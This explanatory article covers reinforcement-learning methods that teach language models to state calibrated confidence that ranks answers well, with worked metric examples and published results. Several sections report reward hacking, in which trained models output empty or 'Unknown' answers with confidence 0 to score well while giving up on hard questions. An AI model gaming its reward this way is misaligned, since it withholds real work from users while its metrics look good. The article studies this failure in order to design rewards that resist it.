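# Training Language Models to Rank Their Confidence by Correctness, and Using Sampled Completions to Estimate Correctness

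## Confidence, correctness and the order of answers

A large language model can write a number from 0 to 1 beside its answer to say how likely the answer is to be right. This number is the model's stated confidence (research papers usually call it verbalized confidence). If these numbers were reliable, a user could act on the answers marked 0.95 and check the ones marked 0.4. Models produce them badly without special training, so researchers have begun to train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the kinds of answers that got higher rewards. Some rewards score each confidence separately, while others depend on the order of the confidences across many answers, so that a model is rewarded more when its right answers have higher numbers than its wrong ones.

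Today's best models still give wrong answers when they could decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), reported in November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol guessed on 55%. The measure comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct, including abstentions, so it is different from the share of all answers that are wrong. Astra recalled more facts on this test than any model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but it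 is poor at recognizing when it doesn't know the answer.

Part of the cause is how developers train and score models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) showed in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that next-word prediction and accuracy-based tests both reward unwarranted guessing. On such a test, a guess sometimes scores a point that a blank would not. Greater accuracy also does not necessarily bring better calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

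If a model can only answer or abstain on a test, it has to choose the confidence cut-off for answering itself, whereas if it states its confidence, the person affected by its errors can choose the cut-off.

### Calibration and ranking

Each answer has a correctness label, which is 1 if the answer matches the reference answer or passes a checker and 0 otherwise. Calibration means that answers given with confidence c are correct a fraction c of the time, so seven in ten answers given with confidence 0.7 are correct. Ranking is the extent to which correct answers receive higher confidence than incorrect ones, regardless of the exact confidence values.

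Calibration and the ability to rank answers by correctness are separate properties, and a model can have either one alone. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe a model that is right 60% of the time and gives a confidence of 0.6 for every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 40% of answers that are wrong. Suppose an equally accurate model gives 0.3 for every right answer and 0.2 for every wrong one. It is poorly calibrated, because the answers marked 0.3 are always right and those marked 0.2 are always wrong, but its confidence ranks every right answer above every wrong one.

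Three common measures treat these two models very differently.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. Put the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between the mean confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right in bin − mean confidence in bin|

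Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use ten bins, a typical choice.

The Brier score is the mean of (c − y)², where c is the confidence in an answer and y is its correctness label. Lower is better, and the calculation doesn't require bins. A model whose confidence is always 0.5 scores 0.25.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1, and random ranking gives 0.5.

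For ten answers, six of them right, the two models score as follows.

| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States 0.6 every time | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| States 0.3 if right, 0.2 if wrong | 0.50 | 0.31 | 1 |

The Brier score favors the model that cannot sort. The reason is that it mixes several ingredients, which a standard identity, the Murphy decomposition, pulls apart:

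Brier score = calibration error − resolution + p(1 − p)

Here p is the overall accuracy, and the calibration error uses the squares of the gaps in ECE. Resolution is how much accuracy varies between answers with different confidences. The constant model has no calibration error and no resolution, which leaves 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The sorting model has the maximum possible resolution, 0.24, but its calibration error is 0.31 because its confidences don't match its accuracy.

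Confidences with the wrong values are easier to fix than confidences that don't separate right answers from wrong ones. A few graded answers are enough to show that the 0.3s should be relabeled as 1 and the 0.2s as 0. Relabeling can't help the constant model, which gives the same number to answers that need different ones. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* about temperature scaling, a popular fix that applies one increasing function to every confidence. It can bring the numbers closer to the true rates of correctness, but it doesn't change the order of the answers.

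Something close to the sorting model turned up in a test on research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model stated its chance of settling each of 87 open problems. The stated chances averaged 0.617, and it settled nine, or 10.3%. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than saying 0.5 every time. AUROC, though, was 0.714. Of the 42 problems to which the model gave a chance in the 0.50s it solved about 5%; of the eight in the 0.80s it solved three. Nobody should have taken "0.8" at its word, but a mathematician deciding which problems to hand over first could have used the list. (With only nine successes, the AUROC is a rough figure.)

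Less extreme cases than the constant model also occur. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three kinds of confidence signal whose ECEs were 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, too close to tell apart. But the behavioral consensus signal had more than twice the resolution of the model's verbal confidence, a difference that ECE alone would not have shown. The comparison is imperfect because the pooled ECEs come from somewhat different questions for each signal.

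*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) found AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.96 for the systems it audited. It notes that even at this level, confidence ranks cases but does not guarantee that the answer in any single case is correct.

### Accepting some answers and deferring the rest

Ranking matters most to someone who plans to use only some of a model's answers. In selective prediction, the user sets a confidence threshold, accepts the answers that reach it, and defers the rest to a person or a stronger model. Coverage is the share of answers accepted, and risk is the error rate among them. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if correct answers tend to rank above incorrect ones.

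Calibration helps the user choose a threshold. If a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated, accepting only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 keeps the error rate at or below 20%, and the user can know this without grading any answers. Without calibration, the user has to find the threshold by trial on questions whose answers are already known. But calibration does not guarantee how many answers will pass. For example, a threshold of 0.8 rejects every answer from the model that always states 0.6.

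To measure the effect of weak ranking, Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To bring the error rate down to 5%, a user would have to discard 52% of the model's correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is still about 28%, and it falls below 5% only when AUROC reaches 0.95. In the studies of factual question answering that they reviewed, AUROC is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. The exact losses depend on the shape of the simulated data, but a modest improvement in AUROC seems unlikely to make them negligible.

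Two measures describe selective prediction directly. AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the error rate among accepted answers averaged over all shares accepted. To compute it for N answers, sort them from most to least confident, find the error rate R₁ of the top answer alone, then R₂ of the top two, and so on down to R_N for all of them:

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) ÷ N

Lower is better. The formula assumes that no two answers tie.

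AURC covers every possible threshold, including many that no one would choose. Coverage at risk, or C@r, instead sets a maximum error rate. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) defines it as the largest share of answers that a threshold can accept while keeping their error rate at or below r percent. In the ten-answer example, C@5 is 60% for the sorting model, because a threshold can accept all six right answers and no wrong ones. C@5 is zero for the constant model, because its answers all have the same confidence and a threshold must accept either all ten, with a 40% error rate, or none.

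### Four answers, two orders

An even smaller example distinguishes AURC from AUROC. A model gives four answers with confidences 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and two of them are right. From most to least confident, the answers could be right, wrong, wrong, right (RWWR) or wrong, right, right, wrong (WRRW).

AUROC is the percentage of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence. Two right and two wrong answers make four pairs. In RWWR, the right answer at 0.9 ranks above both wrong answers and the right answer at 0.6 ranks below both, so AUROC is 50%. In WRRW, each right answer ranks below the wrong answer at 0.9 and above the one at 0.6, so AUROC is also 50%.

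AURC needs the error rate at each step down the list.

| Answers accepted | Error rate, RWWR | Error rate, WRRW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 only | 0% | 100% |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| All four | 50% | 50% |
| Average (AURC) | 41.7% | 58.3% |

The difference arises because errors nearer the top of the list count more. An error in first place is in every accepted set, from the set of one to the set of four, so it adds 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 25/12 to the sum of error rates. An error in second place is not in the set of one, so it adds 13/12. An error in third place adds 7/12, and one in last place adds 3/12. Changing RWWR to WRRW moves one error from second place to first, which adds 12/12, and the other from third place to last, which subtracts 4/12. The sum rises by 8/12, and dividing by four answers gives the gap of 16.7 points. In AUROC, every step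 up or down the list has the same value, so the two moves cancel.

The two orders also have the same ECE (0.50 with ten bins, which puts each answer in its own bin) and the same Brier score (0.325). Only the measures built for selective prediction differ between them, and which order scores better depends on the measure. A user who tolerates 5% errors can accept one answer from RWWR and none from WRRW, so C@5 is 25% for RWWR and zero for WRRW. A user who tolerates 40% errors can still accept only one answer from RWWR but can accept the top three from WRRW, even though WRRW has the worse AURC. Anyone who wants to train a model to rank its answers therefore has to decide which mistakes in the order matter, and a reward based on AUROC will train the model differently from one based on AURC.

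### Training on correctness alone

Developers usually train models on mathematics, code and other checkable tasks with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards only answers a checker accepts, so the reward is the correctness label. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) reduces the many algorithms of this kind to one loop: pick a question, sample several completions from the current model, grade them, turn the grades into weights, and update the model with those weights. A completion is one full response to the question, including the reasoning, the answer and, if requested, a stated confidence.

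Most of the work on ranking builds on one version of this loop, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Older methods trained a second network to predict how much reward a response should earn. GRPO drops that network and instead compares each completion with others from the same prompt (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

Suppose the model answers one question four times. (Real runs use more: Rodriguez and Rohrbach sample 32 completions per question.)

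| Completion | Stated confidence | Reward | Reward minus group mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 0.95 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Right | 0.40 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Wrong | 0.95 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Wrong | 0.10 | 0 | −0.5 |

Subtracting the group mean, 0.5, from each reward gives the last column, called the advantage. The formula in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which here would turn ±0.5 into ±1. Luo and colleagues omit that division. The update then raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in completions with a positive advantage, and lowers it for every token in completions with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how far a single update can go. Training then repeats with new samples for other questions.

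The reward does not depend on the model's stated confidence. A correct answer gets the same reward at 0.95 as at 0.40, and wrong answers are also scored the same at any confidence. The update also applies to the tokens that spell out the confidence, but the model writes these after the answer, when the reward is already fixed. The advantage is therefore the same whichever number follows, so the direct push towards any particular number is zero when averaged over many samples. The confidences can still drift, because the same weights produce both the numbers and the answers, but the reward does not steer them towards reflecting correctness more accurately.

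Davis and Recht show more generally that methods of this family all maximize some increasing function of the probability that the model answers the question correctly. For REINFORCE, the oldest of them, the function is that probability itself, and for GRPO it is close to the arcsine of the probability's square root. A model maximizes any of these functions by always being right, and none of them depends on the confidence it states. Under GRPO, the model also learns nothing from a question if its completions are all right or all wrong, because every advantage is then zero, however poorly its confidences match its correctness.

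Damani and colleagues used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on a modified version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia paragraph. During training the model wrote only its reasoning and an answer; they asked for a confidence afterwards. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50, which is no better than ranking the answers at random. ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37, which is also the model's error rate. The trained model's ECE of 0.37, Brier score of 0.37 and AUROC of 0.50 are exactly what it would get by stating a confidence of 1.0 for every answer. Its calibration improved on these questions because it made fewer mistakes. On six other datasets, where training had barely changed its accuracy, ECE worsened from 0.40 to 0.46.

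Luo and colleagues saw the same thing more directly in their RLVR model. They kept only the questions that all three methods they compared got right, or all got wrong, so that differences in accuracy could not distort the result. On these questions, the RLVR model's mean confidence was 1.00 when it was right and 0.98 when it was wrong.

Teaching a model to state useful confidence therefore requires a reward that depends on the stated confidence. Its designer must choose what to compare that confidence with and how to estimate correctness. Damani and colleagues compare each confidence with the label of its own answer, by subtracting a Brier penalty from the reward. In the methods of Rodriguez and Rohrbach and of Luo and colleagues, the reward also depends on the confidences of other answers from a pool of completions. A lucky guess and a well-known answer can receive the same label, so some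 methods estimate correctness by sampling the model several times on the same question. They count how many completions are right or, when there is no reference answer, how many agree.

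## Scoring each confidence against its own answer: RLCR

Damani and colleagues call their method with the Brier penalty RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. For an answer with label y and confidence c,

reward = y − (c − y)²

In RLCR, a right answer given with confidence c earns a reward of 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one earns −c². At a confidence of 0.4, the reward is 0.64 if the answer is right and −0.16 if it is wrong. At 0.9, it is 0.99 or −0.81. Raising the confidence from 0.4 to 0.9 therefore adds 0.35 to the reward for a right answer and subtracts 0.65 from the reward for a wrong one. Rank-based rewards are meant to improve on this method, which is already strong in theory.

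### The expected-reward test

Suppose an answer has a chance q of being right. Its expected reward at confidence c is

q(1 − (1 − c)²) − (1 − q)c² = 2qc − c² = q² − (c − q)²

The last term is zero when c = q and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being correct. For q = 0.7, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, while stating 1.0 earns 0.40 and stating 0.5 earns 0.45.

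(Strictly speaking, a finished answer is already right or wrong. The chance q describes the position of a predictor that lacks the information or the computing time to settle which. It is the share of right answers among all those that look the same to the model.)

RLCR also rewards the model for giving answers that are more likely to be correct. If an answer has probability q of being correct, the highest expected reward is q², so raising q from 0.7 to 0.8 increases this maximum from 0.49 to 0.64. A deliberately wrong answer has q = 0 and can earn at most 0.

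The Brier penalty without the correctness term lacks this property. Its best expected value is −q(1 − q), which is 0 when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. An attempt with a 0.7 chance of being right gets −0.21 at best, so a nonsense answer with confidence 0 scores higher. Damani and colleagues tried this reward on a model that RLVR had already brought to 63% accuracy. The model soon produced empty or trivial answers with confidence 0. Its accuracy fell to zero, while its Brier score and ECE were both 0, the best possible value.

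This calculation, the expected-reward test, applies to any reward for confidence. We write the expected reward at confidence c for an answer with probability q of being correct, find the c that maximizes it, and check whether that c equals q. We then check that this maximum expected reward increases with q. If the reward also depends on other answers, the expectation has to include their confidences and labels.

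### One reward for every threshold

RLCR is also directly linked to selective prediction. Suppose a user wants an answer only if its chance q of being right exceeds a threshold t. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) considers, among other rewards, one that gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The average reward for answering is then q − t, which is higher than the reward for abstaining exactly when q exceeds t.

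Suppose the user's threshold t is unknown and equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and the system answers whenever c is above t. Averaged over all thresholds, a right answer earns c − c²/2 and a wrong one earns −c²/2. Doubling both gives RLCR's reward. RLCR therefore trains a model for all thresholds at once, weighting them equally. Thresholds above 0.95, which matter most to someone who can tolerate very few errors, get a twentieth of the weight.

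He and colleagues put the threshold in the prompt and trained the model to answer or abstain, without stating a numerical confidence. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining about 19% of the time to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The threshold clearly controlled the model's behavior, though accuracy at the highest setting was still below the required 90%.

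### What RLCR training achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR on the same modified HotpotQA questions they used for RLVR. Each of the 20,000 questions came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions included both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third were missing one, and a third were missing both, so the model had good reason to be unsure. Each completion contained reasoning, an answer, a written analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence. They trained a second pair of models on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers.

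| Training and test questions | Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA, tested on HotpotQA | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, tested on six other datasets | RLVR | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, tested on mathematics | RLVR | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics, tested on five other datasets | RLVR | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
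| | RLCR | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points and improved both calibration and ranking in all four comparisons. Most of the gain came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Having the RLVR model write an analysis only reduced its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without one.

Results on some datasets differ from the averages. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, RLCR had a much worse ECE than RLVR, 0.30 against 0.09. RLVR's ECE was low because the model stated high confidence everywhere and was right 91% of the time. Choosing by ECE would therefore favor RLVR, even though its confidence was useless for finding errors, with an AUROC of 0.50 compared with 0.73 for RLCR.

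Damani et al. left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a detail that also matters for other rewards of this kind. He et al. show why leaving it out can help. If a group contains only two distinct reward values, the division erases the size of the gap between them. For example, a group might have four right answers, two at confidence 0.9 and two at 0.95. Their rewards differ by 0.0075. If the second pair is at 0.1 instead, the rewards differ by 0.80. With the division, both groups get advantages of +1 and −1, so a 0.05 difference in confidence counts as much as a 0.8 difference.

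### The logarithmic score

The Brier penalty is one of many proper scoring rules, which are scores with the best expected value when the stated confidence c equals the true chance of being correct. Another is the logarithmic score, which gives ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. It punishes confident errors far more severely than the Brier penalty does, because its penalty grows without limit as the confidence in a wrong answer approaches 1.

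In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained models with this score, clipping confidences slightly away from 0 and 1 to keep the penalty finite. By itself, the logarithmic score fails the expected-reward test as the Brier penalty does, because its best expected value is 0 at both q = 0 and q = 1 and negative in between. They avoided this problem by generating the answer first and treating it as fixed. Only the confidence tokens receive the training signal, so training can't raise the reward by making the answers worse.

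With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. On medical exam questions, which were not part of the training, AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. A separate probe trained on the model's internal activations matched the method's ECE of 0.02 on TriviaQA, but its AUROC was lower, at 0.82. Because the answers are fixed, this training can't make the model better at answering.

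### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

If a developer replaces the Brier penalty in RLCR's combined reward with the logarithmic score, the best expected reward becomes q + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q). This is −0.19 at q = 0.5 and rises above 0 only when q exceeds about 0.65. On any harder question, an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with confidence near 0, therefore gets a higher expected reward than an honest attempt.

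Damani and colleagues built a toy task to look for this. The model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next one. The logarithmic version gave an invalid answer with confidence 0 nearly every time and scored 0% accuracy, against 34.4% for the Brier version. But on HotpotQA, the logarithmic version kept an accuracy of 59.5% and did not show this behavior. Damani and colleagues suggest that the behavior depends on the data and the size of the model.

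Later work did find it on real questions. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call it confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards allow it. They write a reward as a pair of functions, f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one. A pair is non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

- At every confidence c, the slopes balance: c·f′(c) + (1 − c)·g′(c) = 0. This makes c = q a point where neither a higher nor a lower number pays.
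- f never falls and g never rises as confidence goes up.
- At confidence 0, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The condition at confidence 0 rules out hackable rewards. If the slopes balance, the best expected reward changes with q at the rate f − g. Since f can only rise with confidence and g can only fall, this difference is smallest at confidence 0, and if it isn't negative there, it isn't negative anywhere. RLCR only just meets the condition, because f and g are both 0 at confidence 0. Multiplying the Brier penalty by any number above 1 makes the reward hackable. With a factor of 2, for example, the best expected reward is q(2q − 1), which is negative whenever q is between 0 and 1/2.

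Tan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B with each reward. The table gives accuracy on their own version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, split by difficulty. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, earns 0 under each of these rewards (in the limit, for the logarithmic one). A negative number in the second column therefore means the model earns more by hacking than by trying to answer correctly on a question with a 40% chance of success.

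| Reward | Best expected reward at q = 0.4 | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 0.40 | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 0.16 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | −0.08 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | −0.27 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | −0.24 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Under the doubled penalty, the model kept about five-sixths of its accuracy on easy questions but less than half on hard ones, which fits the theory well. Some of the hacked completions were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A developer who watched only average accuracy during training might miss this, since gains on easy questions can offset the accuracy lost on questions the model no longer tries to answer.

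The logarithmic and doubled-penalty rewards both drove accuracy to almost zero on DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. On the easier BigMath problems, the doubled penalty did almost no harm. Shrinking the logarithmic term to about a fifth also removed the problem, because hacking then earns more reward only when the chance of success is below about 1 in 75.

*Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) offers another repair, which is to use the logarithmic score to train only the part of the completion that states the confidence. This gave good results, whereas including a logarithmic term in a single combined reward often led the model to refuse questions and state extremely low confidence. As in *Rewarding Doubt*, the confidence score then does not influence the choice of answer.

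### Knowing the true chance would also give the best ranking

A model that stated q exactly for every answer would be perfectly calibrated and would also rank its answers as well as its information allows. If two answers have chances q₁ > q₂ of being right, the chance that only the first is right is q₁(1 − q₂), and the chance that only the second is right is q₂(1 − q₁). The first chance is larger by q₁ − q₂, so ranking the first answer higher is more likely to place a right answer above a wrong one than the reverse. Over a large set of answers, sorting by q therefore gives the highest AUROC.

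The same order is best for selective prediction. The expected number of errors among the top k answers is the sum of 1 − q over those answers, which is smallest when they are the k answers with the highest q. This order achieves that minimum for every k, so no other order has a lower expected AURC. Over a large set, it also lets a user accept the most answers before reaching any given error rate.

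In theory, then, RLCR already rewards everything a rank-based reward could, and it rewards calibrated confidences as well. The argument for rank-based rewards has to be that training with RLCR doesn't achieve this in practice.

The Murphy decomposition of the Brier score into calibration error, resolution and base uncertainty helps to locate the shortfall, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends it to every strictly proper score. A finer version separates what the model could have told apart from what it could not. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) gives a general form, which for the Brier score is

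Brier score = mean of (c − a)² + mean of (a − q)² + mean of q(1 − q)

Here a is the accuracy among all answers with the same stated confidence. The (c − a)² term is calibration error. The (a − q)² term is the loss from giving the same confidence to answers with different chances of being correct, and q(1 − q) is the uncertainty that remains even if the model states each answer's chance exactly.

Suppose half of a model's answers have a 0.9 chance of being correct and the other half have a 0.5 chance. If the model states 0.7 for all of them, the three terms are 0, 0.04 and 0.17, for a Brier score of 0.21. If it instead states 0.9 for the first half and 0.5 for the second, the 0.04 term disappears. The average RLCR reward is accuracy minus the Brier score, so this raises the reward from 0.49 to 0.53. A model that begins by stating 1.0 for every answer gets 0.40, so in this example it gains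 0.09 by finding the right overall level and only another 0.04 by learning to rank.

### How training falls short

The HotpotQA results suggest that the model learned how confident to be on average but learned only some of the ranking. With an accuracy of 62.1%, the base uncertainty p(1 − p) is 0.235. The Brier score was 0.21 and calibration error was close to zero, which leaves a resolution of about 0.03, or roughly a tenth of the maximum. (This is an estimate. As *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out, splitting the Brier score this way is uninformative if every answer has its own confidence, so it needs bins.) The pattern is stronger in OLMo-2-7B, an open model from another family. Its ECE was 0.09 after RLCR training, compared with 0.38 after RLVR training, but the RLCR version's Brier score of 0.24 is what it would have got by stating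 0.61 every time, and its AUROC was only 0.58.

Low resolution alone doesn't prove that the reward is at fault, since a small model may be unable to distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones. But on the mathematics problems, a separate classifier showed that some of the missing information was available. It started from the same base model, read the RLVR model's solutions, and had an AUROC of 0.78, against 0.67 for RLCR. RLCR matched the classifier when it followed a short supervised phase that trained the model on 500 better-written analyses of uncertainty. So the reward could produce a better ranking from a better starting point.

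Several of the non-hackable rewards that Tan and colleagues tested have the same optimum, c = q, and differ only in how heavily they penalize confidence that is too high or too low. The rewards that penalize overconfidence lightly tended to produce more overconfident models. If training had reached the optimum, the choice among these rewards would have made no difference.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach argue that because each label pulls a confidence towards 0 or 1, the resulting confidences give little information about how answers compare with one another. In their mathematics runs, a user who tolerated 5% errors could accept only 0.8% of the RLCR model's answers. They also observe that models tend to settle on a few round values, such as 0.8 and 0.9, which creates ties. But Damani and colleagues found confidences spread across the whole range on HotpotQA, so this bunching isn't inevitable.

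On average the pulls towards 0 and 1 balance at q, but noise in the individual rewards makes that average hard to detect. For an answer with a true chance of 0.7 of being right, stating 0.8 instead of 0.7 lowers the expected reward by 0.01. But the reward for a single completion that states 0.7 is 0.91 if the answer is right and −0.49 if it is wrong.

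## Estimating correctness from several completions

A developer can reduce this noise by using more than one label for each question. GRPO already samples a group of completions per question, so the developer can compute two rates from each group. The success rate is the fraction of completions that are correct when graded against a reference answer. The agreement rate of an answer is the fraction of completions that give that answer, and computing it doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

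### Six times Paris, four times Lyon

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" ten times, and six completions give Paris and four give Lyon.

| Answer | Completions | Correctness label | Success rate | Agreement rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris | 6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Lyon | 4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The success rate is the same for every completion of a question, whichever answer the completion gave. If a developer uses it as the target for stated confidence, the target for the Lyon completions is 0.6, and the model learns to state as much confidence in Lyon as in Paris. The agreement rate is calculated separately for each answer, so Lyon gets 0.4. When a question has only one right answer, the two rates are equal for that answer and can differ only for wrong ones.

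If we use each rate as the confidence for these ten completions, the success rate has a Brier score of 0.24 and the agreement rate has 0.16. Agreement does better in this example only because the majority answer is right. If the right answer were Lyon, agreement would still give Paris 0.6, and its Brier score would be 0.36. The success rate would drop to 0.4 for every completion, and its Brier score would still be 0.24.

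If the model states its confidence before it answers, it has only the question to judge, so the natural target is its success rate on that question. *Position* (2026) defines calibration for this case by using a proper scoring rule to compare the stated confidence with the model's accuracy over repeated samples. It notes that the model can't compute this accuracy itself, because someone has to supply the right answers.

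Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, trained a model to state its confidence after its answer. They sampled ten completions for each training question in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and used the percentage that were correct as the target for supervised training on the confidence tokens, without a reward. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AUROC on GSM8K's test questions rose from 0.51 to 0.81 and ECE fell from 0.21 to 0.06.

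A model trained on this target can reach an AUROC of 0.81 even though the target can't separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. The test has one answer per question, so AUROC compares answers to different questions, and a model that gives hard questions lower confidence can order most of those pairs correctly. The ECE result is weaker evidence for the target. When Jang and colleagues trained on random labels instead, ECE was only about 0.05 higher, so much of the improvement didn't depend on correct labels.

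Questions with several right answers cause the opposite problem. If the question had been "Name a city in France", all ten completions would be right, for a success rate of 1, but the agreement rates would still be 0.6 and 0.4. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) found that models became more accurate as the number of right answers grew, while their estimated confidence fell. The effect was stronger in larger models, which alternated among more of the right answers.

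The q that RLCR rewards a model for stating can depend on everything in the completion, including whether the reasoning contains a visible mistake. Neither the success rate nor the agreement rate is quite the same as q, because two completions that both end in "Paris" always have the same rates, however different their reasoning.

### How far off the count can be

Both rates are estimates of what the model would do over endless samples. If the true rate is q, the standard error of an estimate from K completions is

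√(q(1 − q) ÷ K)

For q = 0.5, this is 0.18 with 8 completions and 0.09 with 32. A single label has a standard error of 0.5.

For ranking, we need to know how often these errors change the order. Take two questions with true success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, and sample eight completions for each. Let X be the number of right answers to the easier question and Y the number to the harder one. A completion to the harder question is wrong with probability 0.6, so X + (8 − Y) has the same distribution as the number of heads in 16 tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The questions tie if there are exactly 8 heads, and the estimate reverses them if there are fewer:

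P(tie) = C(16, 8) × 0.6⁸ × 0.4⁸ = 14.2%

P(reversed) = Σ C(16, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁶⁻ᵏ for k from 0 to 7 = 14.2%

Eight completions per question therefore put these questions in the right order only 71.6% of the time. With 32 per question, the chance of a tie falls to 2.7% and the chance of a reversal to 4.0%.

Small groups of completions are also poor at distinguishing among the questions a model answers most reliably. If the model's true success rate on a question is 0.95, all eight completions in a group of eight are correct 66% of the time. With a success rate of 0.85, this still happens 27% of the time. The estimate is 1 in both cases, but a user who tolerates very few errors needs to tell these questions apart.

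Agreement has two further biases in small groups. The first is that every completion agrees with itself. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by counting only the other K − 1 completions. In the example, Paris then gets 5/9 and Lyon 3/9, and an answer that appeared only once would get 0 rather than 0.1.

The second bias affects the share of the most common answer, which many methods use as a confidence. This share is too high on average, because the method selects the answer after seeing the sample. If a model gives each of two answers with probability 0.5, the share of the most common answer averages 0.64 with 8 completions and 0.57 with 32.

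### Counting meanings instead of strings

Researchers first used agreement between completions to choose answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 completions per question, each with its own reasoning, and took the most common final answer, a method they called self-consistency. On GSM8K, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with a single completion that always took the most likely next token, and 74.4% with self-consistency. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning agree on a final answer more often than mistaken ones do. They also found that the share of completions giving the most common answer correlated strongly with accuracy, and proposed using it as a measure of uncertainty.

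Counting is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but in ordinary text the same answer can have many wordings. Suppose three of the Paris completions read "Paris" and the other three read "It's Paris". Exact matching gives each of these strings a share of 0.3, so Lyon becomes the most common answer with 0.4.

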